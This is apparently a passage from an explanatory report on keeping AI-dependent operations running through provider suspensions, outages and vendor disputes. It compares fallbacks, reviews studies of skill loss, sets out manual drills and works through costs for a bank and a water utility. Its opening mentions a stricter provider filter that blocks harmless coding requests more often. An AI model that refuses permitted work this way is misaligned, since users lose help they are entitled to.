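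When the service came back, Anthropic had added a stricter filter, which it said would block harmless coding requests more often and pass them to Opus 4.8. A customer that reconnected on 1 July without new tests would have assumed that nothing had changed. DW reports that the Commerce Department also kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

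A second provider would have helped in June, but government action can affect several providers at once. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. An older model from either company was a safer substitute than the latest one.

### When a supplier loses its own supplier

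Providers can also cut off a customer for business reasons. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the direct access to its Claude 3 models for Windsurf, which sells a programming tool. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf looked for capacity elsewhere and let users connect with their own Anthropic keys.

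Windsurf's users had no part in that dispute. In July 2025, people in China who used Cursor, another programming tool, also lost access to models from American providers because those providers don't serve the country. A water utility could lose access too if the maker of its maintenance software fell out with an AI company or was bought by one of that company's competitors. The utility can ask the vendor which other model the product can use, and whether anyone has tested it.

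Providers also depend on suppliers. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) quotes Elon Musk, SpaceXAI's owner, on the Memphis data center capacity that Anthropic leases. Musk reserved the right to take back the capacity if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, and Willison presumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm.

### Which fallback survives which loss

The June suspension and the September outages would have defeated different fallbacks:

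| Fallback | June suspension | September outages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second provider | Would have worked | Would have worked only with an unaffected provider | May share data centres, or behave differently |
| Older model from the same provider | Would have worked | Would have failed | Shares the provider's infrastructure |
| Open-weight model on the operator's machines | Would have worked | Would have worked | Needs hardware and staff, and may be weaker |
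| Fixed rules or a stored schedule | Would have worked | Would have worked | Can't read text or adapt to unusual conditions |
| Trained staff | Would have worked | Would have worked | Slow, and only as good as their practice |

An older model from the same provider is the easiest substitute to arrange and the most familiar, because the operator probably used it last year. It protects against a faulty new version and against an order that names particular models. But it offers little protection against a problem that affects the whole provider. Notebookcheck lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 among the models that failed in September, along with the newer ones.

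The options in the last three rows don't depend on an outside AI company from hour to hour. For the pumps, the stored schedule is the obvious choice, with an engineer to rewrite it when the weather changes. Staff can handle maintenance orders for a while. If 40 of the day's 200 orders are urgent and each takes ten minutes to write, one planner can finish the urgent ones in under seven hours and leave the rest for later.

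Staff can't approve several card payments a second, so the bank's realistic choices are another model or its simpler rules. It should probably have both, with the rules as the last resort. If staff have tested the rules, the bank can also disconnect a suspect provider on weaker evidence.

### What happens to manual skill

Most continuity plans include trained staff, but those staff may lose their skills. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology in 2025 on four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to highlight suspicious tissue. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% in the three months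 afterwards.

All 19 doctors were experienced, having each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a fall of six percentage points in a few months is alarming. But the study wasn't a randomised trial. The centres recorded 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients could have differed too. The result is a good reason to measure skills elsewhere, but it doesn't establish how fast they decline.

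Later work suggests that AI can also keep people from learning a skill in the first place. In early 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published a randomised trial with 52 programmers, most of them junior, who had to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The AI group wasn't significantly faster. People who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who let it write the code. The trial measured learning over a single session, so it can't show what happens over a career. It still gives the utility reason for concern about its next generation of engineers, who may never have set a pump schedule themselves.

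A 2014 experiment by Stephen Casner and colleagues helps identify which skills are at risk. They tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gradually took away the automation. The pilots could still handle the controls and read the instruments well, but they had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument.

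If control rooms are similar, the utility's engineers will remember how to start a pump. They are more likely to lose the ability to judge how full a reservoir should be on a hot afternoon, or when to distrust a level sensor.

### Drills that test judgement

A useful drill takes the AI's plans away for a whole shift and makes the engineer on duty write the schedule and adjust it as demand changes. A drill that only asks engineers to press the right buttons wouldn't test whether they can do this. The engineer shouldn't see yesterday's AI plan, because copying it would hide a loss of skill. The safety switches and reservoir limits stay in place. The AI service can keep producing plans, as long as nobody sees them until after the drill, when staff compare them with the engineer's schedule.

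The shift should include an added difficulty. A supervisor could feed a false sensor reading into a simulator, or run the drill on a Sunday night when nobody else is around to ask. Some drills should last three days, because a stored schedule may look fine on the first day and leave a reservoir low on the third. New engineers should learn to write schedules by hand before they use the service.

Every engineer has to take a turn at the drill. About five engineers share the control room's shifts, so one drill a quarter would give each of them practice once every fifteen months. Giving each engineer two drill shifts a year would take ten drills. The utility can then track measures such as the lowest reservoir level, the electricity used and the time it took to spot the false reading. If the results get worse from year to year, the manual fallback is weaker than the plan assumes.

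### Paying for something that is rarely used

The case for paying for spare capacity is very different for the bank and the utility. The bank loses $20,000 an hour when its fraud model is unavailable and it has to use simpler rules. With a single provider that is available 99.5% of the time, it would lose about $876,000 a year. Adding a second provider that shared a tenth of the first's downtime would cut the loss to about $91,000, or around $170,000 if the switch failed one time in ten. The bank can therefore justify spending several hundred thousand dollars a year on a second contract, reserved capacity and tests, but a third provider would be worth only about $3,500.

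Losing the pump-speed service costs the utility about $40 an hour in extra electricity. Ordinary outages would cost it around $1,750 a year. Many companies would charge more than that to set up a second model, so the stored schedule is good enough.

Long interruptions matter more to the bank than to the utility. A nineteen-day suspension like the one in June would cost the bank about $9 million and the utility about $18,000 at the same hourly rates. If the bank expects one such suspension every ten years, its average annual loss rises by about $900,000, slightly more than the loss from all ordinary outages combined. The second provider therefore has to be able to carry the full load for weeks.

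The utility's largest expense in preparing for an outage is staff. Ten eight-hour drills a year cost only $3,200 in electricity, at $40 an hour. But if the utility keeps two additional engineers at $100,000 each so that it can run the pumps by hand for weeks, their salaries use up more than half of the roughly $350,000 a year that the pump-speed service saves. The engineers can do other useful work between drills, which lowers the real cost. A finance director who sees two salaries for a job that software already does will still be tempted to cut them, and after a few years without an outage it will be hard to argue against the cut.
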